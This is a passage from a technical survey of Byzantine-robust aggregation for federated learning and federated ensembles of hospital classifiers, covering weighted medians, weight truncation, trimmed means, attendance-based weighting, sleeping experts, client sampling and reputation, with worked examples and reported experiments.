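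A server can use a *weighted median* when clients have unequal weights. For each class, it sorts the clients by the probability they gave, adds up their weights from the lowest probability upwards, and takes the probability at which the sum reaches half the total weight. In the first three-hospital example, false reports doubled hospital C's weight, and its vector (0, 1, 0) then changed the top class in the weighted average to "melanoma". The weighted median of the same vectors is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the answer stays "mole".

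As long as corrupt clients have less than half the total weight, the weighted median for each class stays within the range of the honest clients' values. If they have more than half, they can set the median to any value they choose. The server therefore needs a cap on the combined weight corrupt clients can have.

The ensemble could cap each client's weight share at some value t, which would limit f colluding clients to a combined share of ft. With t = 0.1, four colluders could hold 40% of the weight and overturn any margin below 0.67 in the honest clients' weighted average. With n clients, the cap cannot be lower than 1/n, because the shares must add up to one. It also has to apply to the shares on each query, whereas the ceiling in *ChainLearn* applies to the raw weights.

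Cutting one client's weight raises every other client's share of the total, so the server has to find a threshold that works for all clients at once. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) gives a method for this, developed for federated training, where the weights are dataset sizes that clients report themselves.

The server first chooses α, the largest fraction of clients it expects to be corrupt, and α*, the largest share of the total weight those clients may have together. For a weighted median, α* must be below one half. The server then replaces every reported size n_i with min(n_i, U), where U is the largest whole number for which the heaviest αK of the K clients have at most α* of the total weight.

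For example, suppose nine honest hospitals report 100, 100, 200, 200, 300, 300, 400, 400 and 1,000 cases, and a tenth falsely claims ten million. If the server sets α = 10% and α* = 40%, the heaviest single client may have at most 40% of the weight. The honest hospitals have 3,000 cases in total, so U must satisfy

U / (3000 + U) ≤ 0.4

which gives U = 2,000. The liar's ten million becomes 2,000, and the honest hospitals keep their full weights.

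The heaviest group of αK clients has at most α* of the total weight, so the corrupt clients also have at most α*, whatever sizes they claim, as long as there are no more of them than the server assumed. The server doesn't need to find the false claims. Choosing the largest U that keeps this guarantee also minimizes the total change to the reported sizes.

Protecting against a greater number of corrupt clients reduces the weight of the larger honest ones. If the server in the example sets α = 20%, the two heaviest clients together may have at most 40% of the weight, and U falls to 666. The honest hospital with 1,000 cases then loses a third of its weight.

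Portnoy and colleagues tested truncation with α = 10% and α* = 50% on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Either one attacker claimed ten million examples, or a tenth of the clients claimed a million each. The honest clients in the digit task had at most 60,000 images between them, so the single attacker had more than 99% of the weight before truncation. When the server used the reported sizes unchanged, accuracy fell quickly, even with a weighted median or trimmed mean. Truncation combined with either of these rules withstood the attacks.

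Without attackers, truncation was about as accurate as using the true sizes. Ignoring the sizes altogether was less accurate, especially with the median.

The same method could limit any weight that depends on a client's own report, including the density weights of Kovalchuk and colleagues, which otherwise have no upper limit. In a federated ensemble, the server would need to recalculate U for the clients that answer each query. It would also need a lower α* if it used a weighted average, because a dishonest client with well under half the weight can often overturn the result. The lowest possible α* is α, which requires equal weights.

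### When a close average gives the wrong class

Dhasade and colleagues ask how much protection a robust rule can guarantee when the server needs the right class and not just an accurate average. They start from a definition by Allouah and colleagues. A rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any n vectors v_1, …, v_n and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(v_1, …, v_n) − v̄_S‖² ≤ (κ / |S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖v_i − v̄_S‖²

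where v̄_S is the average of the vectors in S. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the condition has to hold for every possible S. The sum on the right measures how much the vectors in S differ from each other. If all the honest clients send the same vector, the sum is zero for them and F must return exactly that vector. A smaller κ means a tighter limit. For the trimmed mean,

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

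κ is (24/9) × (13/9), or about 3.85, when 4 of 17 clients are corrupt, and 12 when one of three is.

Even a very accurate estimate of the average can give the wrong class. In the earlier example with two certain clients and a third that was almost undecided, the average was (0.50, 0.49, 0.01). The vector (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is only about 0.014 away, but its largest entry is for class 2. If the third client were even closer to undecided, an even smaller error would change the predicted class.

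The guarantee therefore has to involve the margin. Let h̄ be the average that the ensemble would produce if all n clients were honest. For each class, take the standard deviation of the clients' honest probabilities, and let σ be the largest of these. Theorem 1 of Dhasade and colleagues states that corrupt clients cannot move the trimmed mean's answer away from the top class of h̄ if the margin of h̄ is at least

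2 × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ

The fraction of queries on which they can change the answer is therefore at most the fraction whose margin falls below this threshold. (The theorem also assumes that h̄ almost never has a tie for first place.)

The proof adds up two errors. By the definition of robustness, each entry of the trimmed mean is within √(κn/(n − f)) × σ of the average of the clients that are still honest. That average leaves out f clients, so it can differ from h̄ by up to √(f/(n − f)) × σ. The factor of 2 appears because the larger of two entries is sure to stay larger if each moves by less than half the gap between them.

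For 17 clients with 4 corrupt, the theorem certifies an answer only if the margin is at least about 5.6 times σ. For three clients with one corrupt, the margin must be at least about 9.9 times σ. A margin cannot exceed 1, so no answer can be certified unless σ is below about 0.18 with 17 clients or 0.10 with three. If the three hospitals in the first example had equal weights, their margin would be 0.2 and σ would be 0.16, so they would need an impossible margin of 1.6.

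The plain average also has a guarantee, which is sometimes better than the trimmed mean's. A corrupt client can change the gap between two classes by at most 2/n, by switching its vector from certainty in one class to certainty in the other. If 4 of 17 clients are corrupt, they cannot change any answer with a margin above 8/17, or about 0.47. The theorem for the trimmed mean certifies smaller margins only if σ is below about 0.08.

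These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, so the trimmed mean will often withstand the corrupt clients even when the margin is smaller. The server cannot check the condition on a live query, because h̄ and σ depend on what the corrupt clients would have sent if they had been honest.

Dhasade and colleagues note that the analysis extends to weighted averages if the server rescales each client's vector by that client's weight. Unequal weights can then count as disagreement. Suppose about half of the 17 clients have three times the weight of the others, and every client gives the top class 0.8 in a two-class task. After rescaling, the values for that class are about 1.2 and 0.4, so σ is about 0.4 although the clients agree perfectly. The theorem would require a margin of 2.2, but the actual margin is 0.6.

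### An aggregator trained on attacks

Dhasade and colleagues also propose a small neural network, *DeepSet-TM*, to combine the predictions. One part of the network, ρ, converts each client's probability vector into a list of internal features. The aggregator averages these lists, and another part, μ, turns the average into class probabilities:

output = μ((1/n) Σ ρ(z_i))

where z_i is the vector from client i. The order of the clients makes no difference to the average, so the network doesn't have to learn separately that client 3 or client 12 might be corrupt. It also can't learn that one particular hospital is better than the others at recognising a disease.

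The server trains the network on simulated attacks. For each labelled example, it takes all 17 clients' predictions, picks one to four clients at random and replaces their prediction vectors with random ones. It then adjusts these false vectors over 50 steps to make the network's error as large as possible. After trying 300 random choices of corrupt clients, out of 3,213 possible, it updates the network to reduce the largest error it found. When the trained network answers real queries, the server uses the trimmed mean of the features instead of their average, hence the "TM" in the method's name.

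This takes about an hour and a half, compared with one to three minutes without the simulated attacks. The data it requires is a bigger drawback. Dhasade and colleagues reserved 10% of the training data for the server, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 labelled images. All the clients also have to answer these examples honestly, since the threat model allows corruption only once the ensemble is in use.

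In the main experiments, 4 of 17 clients were corrupt and used six attacks in turn. The first four attacks were the crude inversion of their own predictions, the two versions of the Strongest Inverted Attack, and the gradient search. In the fifth, the corrupt clients put all their probability on the class the ensemble rated least likely, and in the sixth, on the class least similar to the ensemble's top prediction. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under the most damaging attack, first for all six attacks and then without the gradient search.

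| Rule | CIFAR-10, all six | CIFAR-100, all six | AG-News, all six | CIFAR-10, no search | CIFAR-100, no search | AG-News, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 | 42.7 | 56.0 | 72.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 | 44.8 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 62.3 | 74.1 |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 | 51.4 | 63.7 | 77.5 |

Trimming added less than three points on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on AG-News, which is less than the variation between runs. DeepSet-TM did far better on both. Without attacks, it was nearly as accurate as the plain average, scoring 79.6% on CIFAR-100 compared with 80.0%.

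Most of DeepSet-TM's advantage, though, comes from the gradient search attack, which the server had trained it against. Dhasade and colleagues therefore leave that attack out of their comparison of the method's components. Without it, DeepSet-TM beats the median by only 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News.

The search also seems to have missed the best attacks on DeepSet-TM. On AG-News, accuracy was 83.2% under the search but 77.5% when the corrupt clients named the class least similar to the top choice. A search that can choose any vectors should do at least that much damage. Tripling the number of steps did not help, so the search probably gets stuck. A better attack might therefore reduce DeepSet-TM's accuracy below the figures in the table.

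The comparison also favours DeepSet-TM because the fixed rules use no labelled data. A server with 5,000 trusted images could instead use them to score the clients or train its own model.

Dhasade and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-100 with the most uneven data split. Leaving out the gradient search, a network trained without simulated attacks and used without trimming was only 30.8% accurate in the worst case, compared with 44.5% for the plain average, which involves no training. Trimming alone raised the network's accuracy to 55.0%, simulated attacks alone to 54.1%, and the two together to 56.7%. Trimming alone therefore provided most of the protection here, and it needs no extra training.

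### A handful of hospitals

Experiments with 17 or more clients may be misleading for medicine, where a consortium often has fewer than seven members. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tests robust rules on three medical datasets that keep the real divisions between institutions: heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin lesions at six centres. The clients in these experiments send model updates instead of predictions, so the accuracy figures may not apply to a federated ensemble, but the arithmetic of trimming and medians does.

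Some robust rules cannot be used with only four hospitals. *Krum*, which selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f corrupt ones, or five for one attacker. *Bulyan*, which combines Krum with trimming, needs 4f + 3, or seven for one attacker. With four hospitals and f = 1, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values and becomes the median. With f = 2, none of the robust rules is valid.

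A rule can meet these conditions and still fail because of the weights. One of the skin-lesion centres has 53.4% of the training images. If the server weights the median by dataset size, that centre alone decides the result, even when everyone is honest. The other five have almost no influence, and Malkani found that leaving the federation would lower their accuracy on their own patients by at most 0.7 points.

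Malkani measured the damage from each attack by comparing the attacked run with one that left the attacker out. This separates the effect of the attack from the accuracy lost when a large hospital stops contributing honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack itself. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the points lost to the attack alone. Accuracy is the average over the lesion classes, in per cent.

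| Rule | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted | Attack damage, unweighted | Attack damage, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 49.6 | 54.8 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| Median | 44.3 | 48.9 | 3.8 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 48.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | 54.6 | 2.9 | 16.1 |

The weighted median did worse than the weighted average, although it is designed to resist attacks. The weighted trimmed mean did much better because it drops values without regard to their weights and uses the weights only to average the rest. Malkani recommends trimming before weighting on any server that uses weights.

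Centered clipping limits how far each update can pull the result away from a reference point. Without weights, it barely reduced accuracy and limited the attack damage to 2.9 points, so Malkani considers it the best compromise. The weighted version failed because the largest centre could pull the result harder than all the others combined.

A client doesn't need a majority to benefit from weights. The largest region in the breast cancer data has 28.6% of the patients. When it attacked, the damage to the median was 3.6 points without weights and 7.9 with them. (The measure there is how well the model ranks patients by survival.)

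Small clients can lose all their influence even if no single client has a majority. In the heart disease data, the Swiss hospital had 6.2% of the patients but no influence on the weighted median. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8% under the weighted median, 63.0% under a weighted average and 69.8% under an unweighted median.

Unweighted rules don't always favour small hospitals either, because they reduce the influence of whichever client is most unusual. In the heart disease data this was again the Swiss hospital, but in the skin-lesion data it was the largest centre. That centre had more than half of the images, but the unweighted median gave it about 8% of the influence. The unweighted median was 5.3 points less accurate than the unweighted average on this data.

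A subtle attack can also harm one hospital without much effect on the others. In one test on the heart disease data, the attacker shifted each number in its update by one standard deviation from the honest average, so that the update looked normal. The accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the unweighted median but hardly changed under the plain average. An attacker can move a median a long way within the range of honest values without sending anything extreme.

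Malkani assumes that hospitals report their dataset sizes truthfully. If they don't, the smallest skin-lesion centre, which has 351 images, could control the weighted median by claiming more than 18,246, the total for the other five. The truncation method of Portnoy and colleagues would prevent this. With honest reports, one corrupt centre and α* = 40%, truncation would also reduce the largest centre's weight from 9,930 to 5,778, so that no centre could decide the result alone.

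### Learning the weights under a cap

A server can also adapt the weights during training within set limits. FedLAW, a method by Parsa and colleagues, requires the weights to add up to one, caps each weight at t, and allows at most s of them to be above zero. If t = 1/(n − f) and s = n − f, the server must exclude exactly f of the n clients and weight the rest equally. A higher cap lets it weight some of the remaining clients more than others, which can help if excluding clients leaves certain classes underrepresented.

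In each round, the server makes a provisional update to the shared model and asks the clients for their losses and gradients at the new point. It uses these to update the client weights as described earlier, keeps the s largest, and adjusts them to satisfy the cap. This takes two exchanges with every client per round instead of one.

The guarantee limits how far the combined gradient can drift from the honest average. It assumes that there are at least 2f + 2 clients and that no corrupt gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximately enforce the second condition by shortening long gradients. The limit becomes looser as the honest clients' losses and gradients differ more, so label skew weakens this guarantee, as it does the trimmed mean's.

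Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderate label skew and 40% of clients flipping their labels, FedLAW's accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative, Bulyan. With stronger skew and reversed gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best alternative. Bulyan's guarantee requires at least 323 clients to tolerate 80 attackers, so it did not apply in the first comparison.

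In a federated ensemble, a server could apply the same cap to weights it learns from predictions, but it might exclude the wrong clients. If it excluded four honest clients out of 17 and kept four corrupt ones, the corrupt clients would have 4/13 of the weight and could overturn any margin below 0.44, compared with 0.31 with equal weights for all 17.

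## Should irregular participation cost a client weight?

A cap on each client's weight protects a query only if enough honest clients answer it. Four colluders among 17 clients with equal weights can overturn margins below 0.31. If five honest clients are absent, only eight remain, and the colluders can overturn margins below 0.5. If nine are absent, the colluders have half the weight and decide almost every query.

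The penalty for erratic participation that Sharma and colleagues suggest would give clients a reason to attend, but in this example it would fall on the honest clients, because they were the ones absent. A quorum would address the danger more directly. If the server answers only when at least 13 of the 17 clients are present, the colluders can never overturn a margin above 4/9, or about 0.44. With a higher quorum, the four colluders could stop the ensemble from answering by staying away.

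### Why clients are absent

Most absences have ordinary causes. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) mentions poor connections, low batteries and devices that need their computing power for other tasks. *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (Wang and Ji, 2023) notes that people with weak devices may also differ from other users in other ways. Penalizing clients for slow hardware could therefore reduce the influence of a particular group's data.

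Slow hardware is the easiest cause to recognise, because the answers still arrive, but late. The server can extend the deadline and check whether the client then answers regularly. Some training methods penalise lateness itself. *FRAIN to Train* (2025), for instance, reduces the influence of outdated proposals on the shared model. This makes sense in training, because an update computed from an old version of the model may not suit the current one. In an ensemble, however, a late prediction is as good as a prompt one if the doctor can still use it.

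A lost connection sometimes leaves traces. Wireless links may deliver only part of a model update (*Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning over Lossy Wireless Links*, 2026), and several clients on the same network may disappear together. But an attacker who floods a hospital's connection can cause the same traces, and an attendance penalty would make this attack more effective. Suppose three hospitals have weights proportional to their attendance, and hospital C knocks hospital A offline for half of the queries. A's weight falls to half of each other hospital's, so C has 40% of the total weight instead of 33%, even after A returns. C can then overturn margins below 0.67 instead of 0.5.

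On any single query, the server can't tell whether a client chose to stay silent or lost its connection. It can make strategic silence harder by asking clients to confirm they are available before it shows them the query. A client that wants to choose queries by content must then drop out after confirming, and the server can check whether those dropouts are more common for certain kinds of patient. Even such a pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, since a slow computer may fail mainly on large scans.

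### More weight for rare participants, or less?

In federated training, clients that participate often pull the shared model towards their own data. Wang and Ji prove this for federated averaging. Suppose client n takes part in each round with probability p_n, and the server gives its updates a constant weight ω_n. With suitable step sizes, training minimises

h(x) = Σ ω_n p_n F_n(x) / Σ ω_n p_n

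where F_n(x) is the loss of model x on client n's data. If the weights are equal, a client that attends twice as often counts twice as much. Setting ω_n = 1/p_n cancels this effect.

The server usually doesn't know p_n, so Wang and Ji's method, FedAU, estimates 1/p_n from the average number of rounds between a client's appearances. A client that participates in every fifth round gets a weight of 5. A single long gap early in training could make this estimate much too large, so FedAU cuts gaps off after K rounds and starts counting again. The main experiments tested FedAU both with K = 50 and with no cutoff.

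Wang and Ji tested FedAU with 250 clients whose attendance was related to the classes in their data. When clients attended independently at random, FedAU with the cutoff reached 77.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.7% on CINIC-10, another ten-class image dataset. Averaging the participating clients equally gave 74.1% and 56.6%. FedAU also did slightly better than weights based on the true probabilities, probably because actual attendance varies by chance. A client with a probability of 0.02 attends 200 of 10,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and FedAU adjusts to the rounds it actually attended.

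Their proofs assume that each client's probability of participating stays the same. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) studies unavailability that changes over time, and its convergence guarantee does not require a limit on how outdated an update may be.

A security penalty would give rare participants less weight, the opposite of what FedAU does. Suppose clients A, B and C attend 10, 8 and 2 of 10 rounds. The table compares weights inversely proportional to attendance with weights proportional to it. The shares are for a round that all three clients attend.

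| Client | Rounds attended | Inverse weight | Share | Attendance weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 14% | 1.0 | 50% |
| B | 8 | 1.25 | 17% | 0.8 | 40% |
| C | 2 | 5.00 | 69% | 0.2 | 10% |

With inverse weights, each client's weights add up to 10 over the ten rounds. With attendance weights, they add up to 10 for A, 6.4 for B and 0.4 for C. C attends a fifth as often as A and has a fifth of A's weight when it attends, so its total is a twenty-fifth of A's.

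C can exploit inverse weights by staying away until there is a query it cares about. When it returns, it has 69% of the weight and can decide the answer alone. FedAU would be especially easy to exploit, because a client that misses the first 50 rounds gets a weight of 50 under the cutoff used in the experiments. A dishonest client doesn't have to wait, since each client calculates its own weight and can multiply its update by that weight before sending it. This helps privacy, because the server needs to see only the sum of the updates, but it prevents the server from checking the weights.

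A can exploit attendance weights by taking part in every round and behaving well until it cheats, which is easy for a computer program. This gives it half the weight when all three clients are present and 83% when B is absent.

The case for inverse weights is also much weaker in a federated ensemble than in training. In training, updates accumulate in a shared model, so extra weight in one round can make up for absence in another. An ensemble answers each query separately, so giving C 69% of the weight on today's patient doesn't improve the predictions for the patients it missed. The correction might still be useful for anything the server learns across many queries, such as a neural network it trains to combine the clients' predictions.

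### Freezing an absent client's weight

A server can also treat absence as neutral and leave an absent client's weight unchanged. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) gives a method for experts that sometimes abstain. An expert is "awake" when it makes a prediction and "asleep" when it doesn't. The server combines the predictions of the awake experts and updates only their weights, rescaling them so that their total is the same as before the update.

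In the simplest version, there are two classes, and the server multiplies each awake client's weight by

(probability the client gave to the true class) / (probability the ensemble gave to the true class)

Suppose three clients each have a weight of 1/3. A gives the true class a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.6, and C is absent. The ensemble's probability is 0.75, so A's weight becomes 1/3 × 0.9/0.75 = 0.40 and B's becomes 1/3 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.27. C's weight stays at 0.33, and the total is still 1. RHUL's lecture slides *Sleeping Experts* describe a sleeping, or absent, expert as following the awake ones. If C had sent the ensemble's prediction, its weight would have been multiplied by 0.75/0.75 = 1 and would still be 0.33.

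The rescaling matters because clients lose weight on nearly every labelled query under the multiplicative update described earlier. With a learning rate of 0.1, an honest client that claims a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time keeps about 12% of its weight after 100 queries. If the server left an absent client's weight unchanged, an equally good client that missed those 100 queries would return with 8.5 times the weight of the one that attended. With two regular clients and one returning client, the returning client would have 81% of the total. With Freund and colleagues' rescaling, it would still have a third.

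The method comes with a guarantee for every client. Consider the queries that client i answered, and measure losses with the logarithmic score. Then

ensemble's total loss ≤ client i's total loss + ln N

where N is the number of clients and both totals cover only the queries that client i answered. The proof is short. Client i starts with a weight of 1/N. On each query it answers, the logarithm of its weight rises by the ensemble's loss minus its own, and on all other queries it stays the same. The weight can never exceed 1, so these differences can add up to at most ln N. Freund and colleagues also prove a version that compares the ensemble with any fixed mixture of clients, and they extend the method to a large family of other updates. The extension is useful because this update is a form of Bayesian model averaging, which rewards exaggerated confidence.

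For 17 clients, ln N is about 2.8. If a client answers 1,000 queries, the ensemble's average loss on those queries is at most 0.003 higher than the client's. If the client answers only ten, the limit rises to 0.28 per query, so the guarantee is weak for clients that rarely participate.

The guarantee also allows a fair number of wrong diagnoses. Suppose the client gives the true class a probability of 0.55 on a two-class query and the ensemble gives it 0.45. The ensemble's answer is wrong, but its logarithmic loss is only 0.2 higher than the client's. It could make 14 such mistakes without using up the allowance of 2.8.

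The guarantee also doesn't cover queries that a good client missed. If only dishonest clients answer a query, the ensemble has to follow them. A saboteur can build up weight, stay away for months, and return with its share intact.

Freezing weights has an advantage over an attendance penalty when clients have good reasons to abstain. In Freund and colleagues' main example, each expert classifies a news article only when a certain word appears in it. Similarly, a hospital that has never seen a certain disease could decline to judge cases in which it suspects that disease. An attendance penalty would encourage it to guess instead.

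The method doesn't encourage honest clients to avoid difficult queries either, because a client that trusts its model never expects to lose weight by answering. Suppose a client believes that the first class has probability q and reports q, while the ensemble's combined prediction is r. The client then expects its weight to be multiplied, on average, by 1 + (q − r)²/(r(1 − r)), which is never less than 1.

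### When sampling gives attackers a majority

When training involves thousands of clients, the server often picks a random sample of them for each round. Attackers can then outnumber honest clients in a round even if they are a small minority overall. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that classical guarantees assume every round has fixed numbers of active and corrupt clients, or at least fixed limits on their ratio.

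Suppose 20 of 100 clients are corrupt and the server samples ten. The chance that k of the ten are corrupt is

C(20, k) × C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the chances for k = 6 to 10 gives 0.39%, or about one round in 250. Over 500 rounds, the chance of at least one corrupt majority is 86%. The chance that at least half of the sample is corrupt is 2.5% per round, because five out of ten is much more likely than six.

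Attackers can overturn the prediction of an ensemble that averages its clients' predictions well before they have a majority. If all 100 clients answer with equal weights, the 20 attackers can overturn margins below 0.25. If a random ten answer, at least three are attackers on 32% of queries, which is enough to overturn margins below 0.43. At least four are attackers on 11% of queries, enough for margins below 0.67. Another 10% of queries draw no attackers. Sampling therefore leaves the attackers' average share at 20% but makes it vary from query to query, and patients whose queries draw several attackers get much less protection.

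These calculations assume that the server chooses the sample and that every client it chooses responds. If it samples only from available clients, attackers can improve their chances by always being available. If all 20 attackers but only 20 of the 80 honest clients are online, the chance of a corrupt majority in a sample of ten rises from 0.4% to 36%.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients a server should sample. Let b be the number of corrupt clients among n. To keep them below half of the sample in all T rounds with probability at least p, it is enough to sample

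ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, b/n) + 2

clients, with the first term rounded up. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are:

D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

With 20% corrupt clients, 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the formula gives 57. The number doesn't depend on n, so 57 clients are enough whether there are 100 or a million. But the formula gives a higher number than necessary for small groups. With 100 clients, counting the possible samples directly shows that 27 are enough.

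In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, 30 of 150 clients were corrupt, and training on images of handwritten characters failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Larger samples also improve accuracy, but only up to a point. With 1,000 clients, about 20% of them corrupt, sampling a fifth of the clients already brings the error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

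Avoiding a corrupt majority is only a minimum requirement. When 15 of 150 clients are corrupt, the formula gives a sample of 26, and Allouah and colleagues set their robust rule to tolerate 11 corrupt clients in that sample. The constant κ in the trimmed mean's guarantee is then about 62, compared with 0.84 when all 150 clients take part. This makes the guarantee on the squared error more than 70 times looser, although the overall fraction of corrupt clients is the same.

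A federated ensemble has less reason to sample clients, because a probability vector is tiny compared with a model update. The server can query every client and miss only those that are unavailable.

### Robust training with missing clients

A corrupt majority in one round can ruin a training run, since all later rounds start from the damaged model. Malinovsky and colleagues limit the damage by *clipping gradient differences*. The server subtracts its previous gradient estimate from each client's new gradient and shortens any difference longer than a limit λ. It then combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to the previous estimate.

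Suppose the gradient is a single number, the previous estimate is 3.0 and the limit is 0.5. An honest client's 3.2 is unchanged, but an attacker's −1,000 becomes 2.5. Even if every client in the sample is corrupt, they can move the estimate only a little. The limit is proportional to how far the model moved in the last step, so it shrinks as training converges.

They tested this with an attack designed to exploit sampling. Five of 20 clients were corrupt, and the server sampled four per round. When the attackers had a majority in the sample, they pushed the model back towards its starting point. Otherwise, they followed the rules. The model stayed near its starting point without clipping but converged to the correct solution with it.

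These attackers misbehave only when at least three of the four sampled clients are corrupt, which happens in 3.2% of rounds, and they behave perfectly in the rest. An attendance penalty would not affect them, and they would get a good score if it were based on their average behaviour.

The drawback of clipping is that the full method occasionally needs a larger round with unclipped gradients, in which honest clients must outnumber corrupt ones. Allouah and colleagues point out that the remaining error grows as these rounds become rarer, so it could be very large when clients have a lot of data. Malinovsky and colleagues leave arbitrary attendance patterns to future work.

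In *asynchronous* training, the server updates the model whenever a client sends something, without waiting for a complete round. Fast clients contribute more often, so the number of corrupt clients matters less than the fraction of all updates that come from them. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) assumes that this fraction always stays below one half. The server stores each client's latest contribution, weights it by the number of updates the client has sent so far, and combines the contributions with a weighted robust rule. One such rule computes a weighted median, drops the contributions farthest from it until it has removed a chosen fraction of the total weight, and averages the rest.

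Dahan and Levy weight clients by their number of updates, which gives frequent participants more weight, whereas Wang and Ji's FedAU gives them less. Dahan and Levy assume that all honest clients draw their examples from the same population, so a client's contribution becomes more precise as it processes more examples and deserves more weight. Wang and Ji allow the clients' data to differ, so extra weight for a frequent client also favours its population. Under strong label skew, weighting by the number of updates would make this bias worse.

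In one of Dahan and Levy's experiments on CIFAR-10, 8 of 17 clients were corrupt but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates. Weighted rules were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones. But the method doesn't stop attackers from sending more updates. If three of ten clients are corrupt and each sends updates three times as fast as an honest client, they send 9 of every 16 updates, or 56%. The server would have to limit how many updates it counts from each client.

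Storing old contributions also helps when dishonest clients temporarily outnumber honest ones, because the absent honest clients still count. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) addresses the same problem when only a sample of clients takes part in each round, and reports stable training on CIFAR-10 where existing methods diverged. But old contributions can lower accuracy. In Wang and Ji's experiments on CIFAR-10, MIFA, which stores every client's last update but has no protection against attacks, reached 70.6% accuracy when clients participated in cycles. Plain averaging of the participants reached 73.3%, and FedAU reached 76.6%.

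Molodtsov and colleagues adapt AutoBant to partial participation. AutoBant relies on trusted examples instead of an honest majority. In the adapted version, the server chooses weights only for the clients present in a round, and the set of corrupt clients may change between rounds.

A federated ensemble can also use trusted examples, but clipping and stored contributions don't carry over directly. The next query concerns a different patient, so earlier predictions don't show what a reasonable prediction would be. But a corrupt majority on one query harms only that query, as long as the server doesn't use the result to update its weights.

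### Penalising harm instead of absence

The arguments for an attendance penalty are weak. The penalty barely affects an attacker that can keep a computer running, but it penalizes hospitals with poor equipment, victims of interference and specialists that abstain for good reasons. The experiments with *ChainLearn*'s attendance bonus don't support a penalty either. If a consortium needs better attendance, it can pay for attendance separately without changing the weights.

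A server that receives the correct answers can instead check how a client affects the answers it contributes to. It has all the probability vectors, so it can recalculate each answer without that client. In the three-hospital example where C doubled its weight, leaving C out changes the answer from "melanoma" back to "harmless mole". If a biopsy shows that the lesion was a harmless mole, the server can attribute the error to C's vector.

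Removing a client and rescoring the same queries is better than comparing the ensemble's accuracy when the client is present and when it is absent. A specialist hospital that answers mainly difficult queries would look harmful in that comparison even if it improved every answer. But removing one client at a time can miss collusion. Suppose three honest clients and two colluders have equal weights, and the honest clients favor the correct answer by an average margin of 0.3. Either colluder could overturn that margin alone, so removing one doesn't correct the answer, and neither is identified as harmful. The server would have to remove both together, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of clients.

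To detect strategic timing, the server can also check whether a client's errors are concentrated on queries where few others were present. Suppose a client is normally wrong on 10% of queries, and on 40 queries it had more than half the weight. It should be wrong on about four of those. If it is wrong on 16, it is probably timing its participation, because an honest client would get 16 or more wrong less than one time in a million. Eight errors are much weaker evidence, because an honest client would get eight or more wrong about 4% of the time, and among 17 honest clients there is a 52% chance that at least one would.

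Quiet periods may also have harder cases. If most hospitals answer only during the day, the queries at night may be mostly emergencies, and every client will make more mistakes on them. The server should therefore compare a client with others that answered the same queries, although quiet periods have the fewest other clients to compare. A client that waits for a quiet night and attacks only once will not leave enough data for any such test, and a client that the server catches may try to rejoin under a new name.

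## Can a track record protect the ensemble?

Rejoining under a new name helps a dishonest client only if the server keeps a record of the old one. Medians and trimmed means use no such record, because they combine each query's predictions separately. A server can instead keep a *reputation* for each client and update it after every query. Past behaviour can reveal dishonesty too slight to notice on any single query, but a client can also earn a good reputation to exploit later.

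### Small harms in the same direction

Suppose honest clients' probabilities for melanoma vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.1, independently across queries, and a dishonest client lowers each of its probabilities by 0.05. On one query, this shift is half a standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably. But over 100 queries, the standard deviation of an honest client's average deviation falls to 0.01, so the same shift is five standard deviations.

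Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that federated training needs this kind of memory. They consider rules that ignore which client sent what in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Let δ be the fraction of corrupt clients, σ² the variance of the honest clients' gradients and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. If there are enough clients, then for any such rule there is a training problem on which the expected error stays at least of order

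δσ²/μ

however long the training lasts. The attackers hide a small push within the normal variation of the gradients and repeat it in every round.

The remedy is *momentum*. Instead of its latest gradient g, each client sends a running average m, which it updates according to

new m = (1 − β)g + β × old m

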